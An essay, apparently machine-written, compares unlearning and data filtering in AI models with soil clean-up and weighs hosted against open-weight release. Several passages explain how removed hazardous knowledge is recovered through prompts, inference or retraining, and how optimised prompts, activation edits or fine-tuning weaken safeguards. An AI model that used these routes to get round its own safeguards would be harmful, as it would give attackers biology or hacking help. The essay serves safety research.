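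The test also depends little on stored facts. Maier describes tasks built on recently disclosed flaws, in which the model receives the program's source code and a short hint. The test is therefore open-book, like the one that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models passed. A test of the model's recall of known attacks might have shown a larger effect.

O'Brien and colleagues offer a partial explanation for when filtering works. Two other studies filtered toxic and harmful text from pretraining data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't depend on particular knowledge.

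Hacking fits neither description. It requires a good deal of knowledge, but much of that knowledge is ordinary programming. Hacking is also a skill, but that alone does not make it hard to leave out, because Lee and colleagues' models that had never trained on Korean or multiplication were slow to learn them. In the successful cases, the permitted text does not teach what the developer wants to leave out. English web pages contain little Korean, and general biology texts do not mention what one paper found about one virus. Ordinary code teaches most of what an attacker needs, so the background level for hacking is high and rises as the model gets better at programming.

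Filtering therefore suits facts about particular pathogens, but probably not the laboratory judgement needed to use them. It is even more limited for hacking, because to bring K3.1 Pro down to its predecessor's 33%, Moonshot would probably have had to give up much of the coding ability that people would use the model for.

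## Where does the comparison with soil fail?

The test that Kimi K3.1 Pro did so well on supplied the source code of the programs to attack, so filtering the training data couldn't have kept that information from the model. Soil is different because once crops have removed the cadmium, it stays clean until someone spreads more. Metal also doesn't appear or vanish by itself, so people can check how much was removed. At Shaoxing, the cadmium in the stonecrop harvest roughly matched what the soil had lost.

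Nobody can add up knowledge the way they can add up a contaminant in soil, because the same knowledge can be in many places at once. Copying a fact into a prompt leaves the source intact, and a fact missing from one model's weights may still be on a website or in another model. Removing knowledge from a model therefore doesn't stop the model from using it later if someone supplies it in a prompt.

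### Knowledge that returns in the prompt

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues against relying on unlearning to prevent misuse. Language models can learn a new idea from a description in the prompt and apply it at once, which researchers call in-context learning. A user can therefore describe what the developer removed, and the model may then answer as it would have before the removal.

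In their example, a model represents a tiger as a big, striped cat and a zebra as a big, striped animal that gallops. If a developer removes "tiger", the model still has "big", "striped" and "cat", and one sentence in a prompt can recombine them. Removing "striped" as well would make that harder, but the model would then have trouble with zebras.

The argument applies even to perfect unlearning, because no method can do better than a model that never trained on tigers, and that model can follow the sentence too. Shumailov and colleagues reported no experiment, but an open-book test that O'Brien and colleagues ran a year later supports their argument. Filtered models in that test used hazardous facts well once they had the abstract.

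O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the text with a search tool could read it without the model, so the model adds little. This argument is stronger if the hard part is getting the text than if it is understanding it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, imagine a user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule but needs help with steps they don't understand, or lacks one harmless-looking detail. They leave open whether a model would help such a user much more than a search engine does.

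The open-book test doesn't settle this either, because its questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. It shows that a filtered model can find an answer in a text, but not that it can explain a difficult text.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and answers. They expect such filters to be imperfect, because whether a text is harmful depends on its context, and they point out that a user can learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing. Filters also don't protect an open-weight model, because its users can leave them out. Shilov and colleagues expect models trained with their masking method to have the same weakness as models trained on filtered data, and present the method as one safeguard among several.

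A provider that keeps its weights private can even use the weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of sensitive material only when it serves trusted users.

When the prompt supplies the hazardous knowledge, methods that scramble a model's activity prevent its use better than methods that remove knowledge. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) made two models forget facts about some of the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark, then put those facts in the prompt and asked about them. All six unlearning methods made the models worse at using the facts. Models treated with RMU, which scrambles activity, scored below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

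Peng and colleagues regard this as a defect because they are thinking of private records and copyrighted books, which a user may legitimately supply and want help with. They added a third term to the loss, which rewards the model for answering as the original model would whenever the prompt contains the fact. RMU's scores rose to 0.99 and 0.97, and the models still failed to recall the facts unaided. A developer worried about weapons would leave that term out, but the protection this gives is only as durable as the rest of RMU.

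### Knowledge worked out from what remains

The comparison likened a model that recovers a lost fact from related ones to soil that resupplies dissolved metal. But soil draws on a limited stock that shrinks with every harvest. A model that derives a fact from two others still has both, and can derive it again as often as anyone asks. We therefore have less reason than in soil to expect a lasting benefit from removing only the most available part.

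*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning superficial if the model loses a fact but keeps others that imply it. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, give the example of a model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, but still has both down as children of Arthur and Molly. They call a chain of facts that implies the target a supporting path. Since the inference needs every fact in the chain, they define the confidence of a path *P* as

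*C*(*P*) = min *u*(*t*) over all facts *t* in *P*

where *u*(*t*) is the model's confidence in fact *t*. Deep unlearning requires the confidence in the target, and in every path to it, to fall below a chosen threshold.

A path breaks if the model loses any one fact in it, so the method of Wang and colleagues searches for the set of facts with the lowest total confidence that breaks all the known paths. If the only paths run through the two parents, the model has to lose one fact about Arthur and one about Molly as well as the target. In tests on models with 27 and 31 billion weights, the method produced much deeper forgetting than removing the target alone, and the models stayed useful.

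Family trees follow simple rules, and the method can cut only the paths it finds. The paths to a hazardous fact may include ordinary chemistry. Bogen and colleagues note that high-school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, and that removing all of it would go too far. Standard tests don't measure whether a model can recover removed facts by combining others. According to *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), which proposes a benchmark for such recovery, WMDP includes no questions that require combining several facts.

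Models can also draw such inferences while they train. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and other, named cities. The model could then say that the city was Paris and answer questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. A filter that removed every document naming the city would have left this training data in place. But scattered hints rarely specify a laboratory method as exactly as a few distances specify a location. The experiment shows that filtered knowledge can return this way, but it does not show how often that happens.

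Inference also means that the background level of hazardous knowledge can rise as models improve. A model that reasons better can probably work out more from the same permitted texts, whereas the natural cadmium in a field doesn't increase when farmers breed better crops.

### One set of weights

Cadmium and potassium are separate substances even when they are bound to the same grain of clay, whereas hazardous and ordinary knowledge in a model share weights. Changes aimed at hazardous abilities therefore spread through the shared weights and damage ordinary scientific knowledge, an effect that *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) calls "concept bleeding".

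Researchers had long assumed that this sharing, or entanglement, causes the damage, but earlier studies varied the data or the unlearning method and kept the model the same. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt varied the model in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (September 2026). They trained six models of 254 million weights on Wikipedia, using selective gradient masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. As a side effect, masking makes biology and other subjects produce more distinct internal activity. They wanted only this effect, so they never deleted the marked part.

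They then applied three unlearning methods to each model, with biology as the forget set, and compared the damage to unrelated subjects once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With a weighted form of gradient ascent and with RMU, the damage to the most separated models was about a quarter of the damage to the model trained without masking. With the third method, which pushes all the weights away from their old values, it was about three quarters.

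The results point in the same direction, but some are weaker than others. The error ranges overlap for the third method. RMU did so little damage to begin with that a fourfold reduction is small in absolute terms, and the 20% model did as well under RMU as the well-separated ones. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed something besides entanglement. They measured damage but did not test whether retraining would restore the biology knowledge.

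Still, the experiment suggests that developers can partly control how hard it is to separate knowledge of biology from the rest of a model through how they train it, whereas growers cannot change the chemistry that makes lead hard to extract.

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows the worst-case effect of sharing in a network small enough to trace completely. The network compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them, so the features have to overlap. In the main experiments, features A and B lie at opposite ends of the same axis.

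Erasing that axis removed B but more than doubled the average error on A, from 0.020 to 0.046. Training the network to stop reporting B, with its first half frozen, left A unharmed but only hid B. The network's score for detecting B, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, had dropped to 0.505, but it rose to 0.815 when the researchers restored a single number, a constant added to B's output. They also checked inputs without B, because another change that also raised that output had merely made the network report B when only A was present.

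If two features overlap only partly, a linear edit can remove one and leave the other intact, but it has to magnify some of the activity by a factor of at least

1 / √(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. For ρ = 0.5 the factor is 1.15, and for ρ = 0.99 it is about 7, which would magnify errors as well. When the directions coincide or are exactly opposite, no such edit exists. Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models behave the same way, and real knowledge is rarely a single direction. Their result does show that "remove B and keep A" can be an impossible instruction, however good the method.

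Cleaning soil has side effects too. Digging out the topsoil removes its organic matter, nutrients and living organisms, and every harvested crop takes some nitrogen and potassium along with the metal. Filtering can be just as crude. The strict filter in Shilov and colleagues' experiment also deprived the model of much of its knowledge of medicine and chemistry. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so even a filter for a single subject loses good text if it drops whole documents.

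After extraction, a farmer can add compost and fertiliser without putting the cadmium back, but a developer who retrains a model to restore its ordinary knowledge of biology may also restore some of the hazardous knowledge. The case for extraction is therefore weaker in a model than in a field wherever the two kinds of knowledge are closely related.

### People look for the easiest route

Rain, roots and grazing animals come into contact with a pollutant in much the same way each year, so an average over the field is a reasonable guide to the harm. But someone who wants a dangerous answer from an AI model can try several approaches and tell other people which one worked.

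Suppose there are ten ways to get an answer out of a model, each taking an hour, and a safeguard raises nine of them to a thousand hours. The average is now about 900 hours, but anyone who knows the tenth way still needs only an hour. How well the knowledge is protected therefore depends more on how long the easiest way takes, plus the time needed to find it, than on the average.

The two kinds of safeguard that O'Brien and colleagues compared had different weak points. Circuit breaking held up better than filtering against prompts that contained worked examples, but worse against prompts that a computer had optimised. When the testers altered the models' internal activity directly, circuit breaking strengthened with a second method did better on questions with four answers to choose from, while filtering did better when the test scored each answer separately. Averaging these results would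 make the safeguards look similar, but an attacker would see which one the developer had used and exploit its weakness.

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) give the same warning about measurement in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. There are so many ways to extract knowledge from a model that focusing on a few can hide failures elsewhere, so they want testers to deliberately attack the safeguards.

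Some people deliberately try to get hazardous knowledge out of a model, and they learn better ways to do it over time. Soil scientists allow for the people most exposed to lead, such as a child who swallows contaminated soil, but that child isn't searching for the lead. This difference counts against stabilisation more than against removal. If the knowledge is still in the weights, one new trick may release it. A model without the knowledge can give the answer only if the prompt supplies it, the model can infer it, or someone trains it back in.

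### Destroying knowledge in place

Microbes can destroy petrol in soil, but nobody can destroy a metal there, because it is a chemical element. The comparison therefore has only two strategies, holding the metal in place or removing it. Knowledge in a model doesn't have this limit, so destroying it may be possible.

In one sense, deletion already destroys what it removes. When a developer sets a weight to zero, the old value is gone unless someone has kept a copy. It does not leave the model the way cadmium leaves soil in a crop. Deleting the marked part of a model after gradient masking is therefore closer to breaking down a pesticide than to phytoextraction, and so is replacing all of a model's weights with random numbers before rebuilding it by distillation.

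It is less clear whether further training can destroy knowledge by overwriting it. Samanta and colleagues tested this in their small network. They took networks that had stopped reporting B, unfroze the first half, and trained only the other 15 outputs. B's contribution to the internal activity shrank from 0.2 to 0.0025, although the loss did not include B's output. In a control run without B in the input, its contribution stayed at exactly 0.2.

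Their explanation is that B was getting in the way. Under simplifying assumptions, the error on the other outputs is

*L*(**v**) = *L*(0) + (σ²/*n*) · **v**<sup>T</sup>*H***v**

where **v** is B's contribution, σ² is how much B varies, *n* is the number of outputs, and *H* describes how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction of **v**. Training lowers the error by shrinking **v**, so the same sharing that made B hard to remove cleanly also helped to overwrite it. But in directions where *H* is zero, B disturbs nothing, and training has no reason to touch it.

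The overwriting was incomplete. A linear probe could no longer detect B (0.508), but a more flexible one still scored 0.718, compared with 0.931 before any suppression. Adding a little random noise to the activity lowered that score to 0.506, so the remaining trace of B was weak and easily disrupted.

The evidence from language models is mostly discouraging. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that their false biology papers failed because rewriting each paper separately didn't give the model a coherent set of false claims to replace the correct ones. The bilingual model that learned to imitate an English-only one also kept its Korean ability.

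The outcome of unlearning may also depend on the model's earlier training. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes unlearning in versions of Llama-3.2-3B whose earlier training had followed six different orders. The forgetting was deep, extending to paraphrases, after two of the orders and superficial after the other four. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that destroyed a fact in one model will destroy it in another.

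Chemists don't call a pesticide destroyed just because they can no longer detect the original compound. DDT, for example, breaks down partly into DDE, which is also toxic and lasts for decades. Similarly, overwriting knowledge in a model should count as destroying it only if the model relearns it as slowly as a never-exposed model learns it, and flexible probes find no more of it than they do in the never-exposed model.

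### Data, knowledge and outputs

Removing cadmium from a field lowers the concentration that the law regulates, the amount that crops can absorb and the amount that can wash into a river. Soil scientists therefore rarely need to say which of these they want to reduce. With an AI model, a method can achieve one of the corresponding aims without achieving the others.

Bogen and colleagues object that the word "unlearning" covers both removing the influence of particular training data and suppressing certain outputs. A developer can be sure of removing the data's influence only by training without the data, and even then the model may still produce the unwanted outputs. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because some of those pictures are personal photographs in which the character appears. A filter can block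 such outputs, but it leaves whatever the model learned in the weights.

Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish removing data from controlling what a model can do. They consider deleting identifiable personal records the most promising use of unlearning. Dangerous abilities are harder to remove because they come from combining many pieces of knowledge, most of them harmless, and a model may rebuild an ability from the remaining pieces. Removing knowledge can also backfire, since a model that no longer understands security flaws may fail to avoid them in the code it writes.

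Together, the two papers suggest three aims.

| Aim | What achieves it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the data | Training without certain documents | The model may learn the same facts from other documents or infer them |
| Remove the knowledge | Weights that no longer help anyone recover the facts | A user can put the facts in the prompt |
| Prevent the outputs | Refusals, filters or scrambled activity | The weights may still hold the facts, and whoever has the weights can retrain them |

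None of the three aims limits what people do with an answer that looks harmless by itself. The first may be enough for someone who wants their medical records deleted. Most studies of hazardous knowledge claim to achieve the second but test the third, because they ask the model questions and count the right answers.

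## When is it enough to leave the knowledge in place?

US law often allows a pollutant to stay in the ground as long as someone keeps checking on it. The main rules are in section 121 (*Cleanup standards*) of the Superfund law, a 1980 statute for cleaning up the country's most polluted sites. Congress added the section in 1986.

### What the clean-up law requires

Under Section 121, officials are to prefer treatment that "permanently and significantly reduces the volume, toxicity or mobility" of a pollutant. Because of the "or", a treatment that only makes a metal less mobile can qualify if the effect is large and lasting. Moving untreated soil to a landfill elsewhere ranks last wherever a practicable treatment exists. Both binding and extraction can pass or fail the legal test, depending on how long the benefit lasts.

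Permanence is only one of several considerations. Officials also have to count the cost of maintaining a remedy for as long as necessary, and of a second clean-up if the first one fails. *Remedial Objectives, Remedy Selection, and Site Closure*, from the National Academies, lists nine criteria for comparing remedies. Every remedy must protect health and the environment and comply with other applicable rules. Permanence and reduced toxicity, mobility or volume are "balancing" criteria, which officials can trade off against practical matters. If they choose a remedy that does not meet the preference for permanent treatment, they have to publish their reasons.

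The law requires a review at least every five years wherever hazardous substances remain. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the programme, and its regulations apply this rule to any site still too polluted for "unlimited use and unrestricted exposure". The reviews continue for as long as EPA or another authority restricts future uses of the land. Since metals don't break down, a phytostabilised site may need reviews indefinitely. If a review finds that further action is appropriate, the government must take it or order someone else to.

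Between reviews, many sites depend on land-use restrictions, which regulators call *institutional controls*. EPA's *Long-Term Stewardship/Institutional Controls in Superfund Settlements* gives examples such as zoning rules, bans on drilling wells, and deed restrictions that bind later owners. These controls leave the pollutant where it is and limit what people do near it. According to EPA's *Superfund* page on these controls, the agency expects treatment or physical barriers to deal with the most dangerous waste, so legal restrictions are not supposed to be the only protection there.

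A restriction protects people only while someone enforces it, and ITRC, a US coalition of environmental regulators, stresses that these institutional controls need continuing management. In March 2025, EPA's inspector general (EPA OIG, 2025) found that the agency's regional offices could not effectively use its data system to oversee the controls. It recommended, among other things, that the regions update the data during their five-year reviews.

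Five years can also be too long to wait between inspections. In the Iron King mine trial, an experiment rather than an official remedy, the treated surface was turning acidic again and releasing zinc by the third year, although the plots with the most compost and seed held up much better.

### A model that its developer hosts

Stabilisation makes sense for a site that someone can revisit. The developer of a hosted model has similar access to the model. It can screen questions and answers with classifiers, check who its users are, close the accounts of those who misuse the model, and repair safeguards that fail.

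*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares the safety policies of companies including Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Among the measures it identifies are limits on access and on the model's behaviour, to prevent misuse, and security against theft of the weights. A hosted model needs both, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without any of the other safeguards.

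In October 2026 the French company Mistral briefly used controlled hosting to give some users more access than others to the same model's knowledge. The new model, Mistral Large 4, is unusually good at finding and fixing security flaws. On 6 October Mistral opened a preview on its own servers and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. In the meantime, cybersecurity firms, other vetted partners and state authorities could use the model with less moderation and more of its hacking ability.

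A simple calculation shows why control over access adds so much to a refusal. Let *a* be the share of malicious requests that the model fails to refuse, and *b* the share of those that also get past the classifier. If a person makes *k* independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *a* · *b*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Suppose the model refuses 97% of malicious requests and the classifier stops 90% of the rest, so *a* is 0.03 and *b* is 0.1. Without a classifier, *b* is 1.

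| Safeguards | Success within 3 attempts (%) | Success within 100 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and a classifier | 0.9 | 26 |
| Refusals alone | 8.7 | 95 |

A host that closes an account after three suspicious requests keeps most people in the first column. Someone who has downloaded the model can make unlimited attempts without a classifier, which puts them at 95% even if they never retrain the model.

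Real attempts are not independent. People learn from failures and can open new accounts unless the host checks identities, but a model that has refused a request once will often refuse it again. The percentages are therefore only illustrative, but limiting the number of attempts clearly matters, and only a host can do that.

### After the weights are public

The developer of an open-weight model loses these powers on the day of release. It could still carry out the equivalent of Superfund's five-year review by testing its own copy, but it could no longer act on the result.

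Any protection that travels with the model has to be in the weights. In announcing the release of Large 4's weights, Mistral described built-in "guardrails", meant to distinguish defensive from malicious work, as the safeguard. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the release on 29 October. By Mistral's measurements, the model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, averaged over prompts from three public tests, the highest rate among the open models Mistral compared. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused 51%.

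The figure applies to the model as Mistral released it. Reproducing a security flaw takes the same work whether the person means to patch it or exploit it, so whether the model helps has to depend partly on what users say their purpose is. Mistral also advertises that customers can customise the model. A company that does so could weaken the guardrails by accident, as happened with most of the chat models that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless data.

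Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, raises the same problem. Amazon (2026) presents open weights as a way for customers to run the model on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data. The download page lists 598 billion weights and a licence specific to the model. A licence is the closest thing an open-weight model has to a deed restriction. It can give a developer grounds to sue a company that breaks its terms, but an anonymous user can ignore it, and nobody inspects users' systems to check that they comply.

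Amazon also has a safety framework for its most capable models, which commits it to applying safeguards when tests show that a model has crossed a "critical capability threshold", such as being able to guide someone in making a biological or chemical weapon. If a later test shows that a hosted model is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can add safeguards that week. For an open-weight model, the test has to be right before release and allow for what other people could add by retraining the model.

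A developer can also filter the training data before release, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the effect depends heavily on the subject. Filtering worked far better against hazardous biology knowledge in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments than against Kimi's hacking skills.

### Why keep the knowledge?

Mistral makes the strongest practical case for keeping hazardous knowledge in a model, at least in cybersecurity. On one test, a model has to reproduce a real flaw in open-source software and then patch it. The preview of Mistral Large 4 scored 82%, while two leading closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored near zero, which Mistral attributes to refusals. Defenders often need to prove that a flaw is real before anyone will fix it, so a model that refuses to do this, or is unable to, is of little use to them.

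Mistral also argues for releasing the weights. A security team that loses access to a hosted model during an attack could be in serious trouble. In *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in* (Ortiz, 2026), Guillaume Lample, the company's chief scientist, says that open weights let companies build their defences without fearing that the model will be discontinued. The power to withdraw a model is the host's best safeguard, but it also puts customers at risk.

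Avoiding provider-level refusals and gaining independence from the provider are separate arguments for a public release. In Mistral's preview, vetted partners had access to the model with reduced moderation while it was still on Mistral's servers, so defenders can avoid those refusals without a public release. But a hosted model can't give them independence from the provider. A contract that guarantees access, or a copy of the weights for selected customers only, might meet much of that need, though each additional copy could also be stolen.

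Keeping the knowledge may also help a model write secure code and refuse more selectively. It makes mistakes easier to correct, because a host can relax a classifier that proves too strict.

Stabilising is also quicker and takes less compute than removal. Mistral's measured refusal rate rose from about 95% to 97% between the preview and the release, after three weeks of further training that also improved the model's coding. Filtering requires pretraining a new model, and a thorough rebuild with UNDO takes most of the compute that pretraining would.

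Deeb and Roger concede that safety may not require removing the knowledge. If getting a fact out of a model takes more effort than finding it in a library, leaving it in the weights adds little danger. This is sound, but it is harder for developers to measure. They would have to show that *every* practical route to the knowledge takes a lot of effort and will continue to as people find better methods. An open-weight developer can make that prediction only once, and it has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy of the model.

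### Why remove it?

Removal reduces the need for uninterrupted monitoring, which is why Gerner and colleagues prefer extraction in soil and O'Brien and colleagues favour filtering for open-weight models. Even a public agency with a legal duty to monitor can fail to keep it up, as EPA's trouble tracking its land-use restrictions shows. An AI company may close, change owners or stop paying to monitor an old model.

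The risk of theft is the other main argument for removal, and it applies to hosted models too. A stolen model is in effect an open-weight model held only by criminals or a foreign government. METR's list includes weight security for this reason, but good security only lowers the chance of theft. If the knowledge was never in the weights, a thief has to supply it.

Safeguards on one model also protect the public only while no other model offers the same help. On Amazon's own unpublished software tasks, Ergo solved 65.4%, more than two closed models of the previous generation, GPT-5.5 (55.3%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (40.8%). The current closed models Opus 5.5 (85.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (80.8%) were well ahead of it. These tasks don't test whether hazardous abilities follow the same pattern, but if they do, a hosted model's safeguards may keep an ability scarce for only a generation or so.

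This weakens the case for guarding one hosted model indefinitely, and for removing knowledge from an open-weight model that is no more capable than others already in circulation. Removing hazardous biology knowledge from Qwen3.5, for example, offers little protection while the original is still available. Removal helps most in the first open-weight model to reach a new level of ability.

### Two developers with the same model

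Suppose two developers have identical copies of a finished model. It knows a good deal of hazardous biology and is skilled at hacking. One developer will host it and the other wants to publish the weights. They can compare the value of removing the knowledge with four quantities:

- *t*, the chance that the weights become available to people who would misuse them
- *G*, the harm that removal would prevent while a host guards the model
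- *B*, the harm that removal would prevent if those people had the weights
- *V*, the cost of removal, including the loss of legitimate uses

Removal is worthwhile if

(1 − *t*) · *G* + *t* · *B* > *V*

For the developer who publishes the weights, *t* is 1, so the condition becomes *B* > *V*. For the host, *t* is the chance that the weights will be stolen. *B* includes only what removal would prevent, so it is small if people can easily teach the model the knowledge again, infer it or find it in another model.

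The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units, with *G* set at 1 and the host's chance of theft at 5%. Their order reflects the evidence. Filtering works well for hazardous biology knowledge, while removing that knowledge from a finished model works less well and also removes some ordinary biology knowledge. Filtering out hacking knowledge does little unless the model also loses much of its coding ability.

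| Way of removing knowledge | *B* | *V* | Harm prevented for the host | Harm prevented for the publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: train a new model on filtered text | 70 | 30 | 4.5 | 70 |
| Biology: cut it out of the finished model | 25 | 30 | 2.2 | 25 |
| Hacking: train a new model on filtered text | 10 | 50 | 1.5 | 10 |

In all three cases, the host should keep the knowledge and spend its money on classifiers, checks on users and security for the weights. This depends on how secure the weights are, because in the first row removal becomes worthwhile once the chance of theft exceeds 42%. More dangerous knowledge would lower that threshold, to just over 4% if *B* were 700.

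The publisher should remove the biology by training a new model on filtered text. With these numbers, removing it from the finished model isn't worthwhile, but the unmodified model may still be unsafe to publish. The inequality only compares two versions of a model, so it can't show whether the publisher should release either of them. To decide that, the publisher has to weigh the benefits of release against all the harm the released version could do, including harm that removal would not prevent.

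This problem is worst for hacking, because removal prevents so little of the harm. If the publisher judges, as Mistral argues, that defenders would gain more than attackers, it can release the model with the ability intact. If not, refusal training won't change that judgment much, and it is safer to host the model instead of releasing it and give defenders wider access.

The developer can also host the model before publishing its weights, as Mistral did for about three weeks. This gives outside testers time to look for dangerous abilities and try retraining the model while the developer can still change it or cancel the release. A developer that waits longer than necessary can still publish the weights later, but it can't take them back after publishing them.
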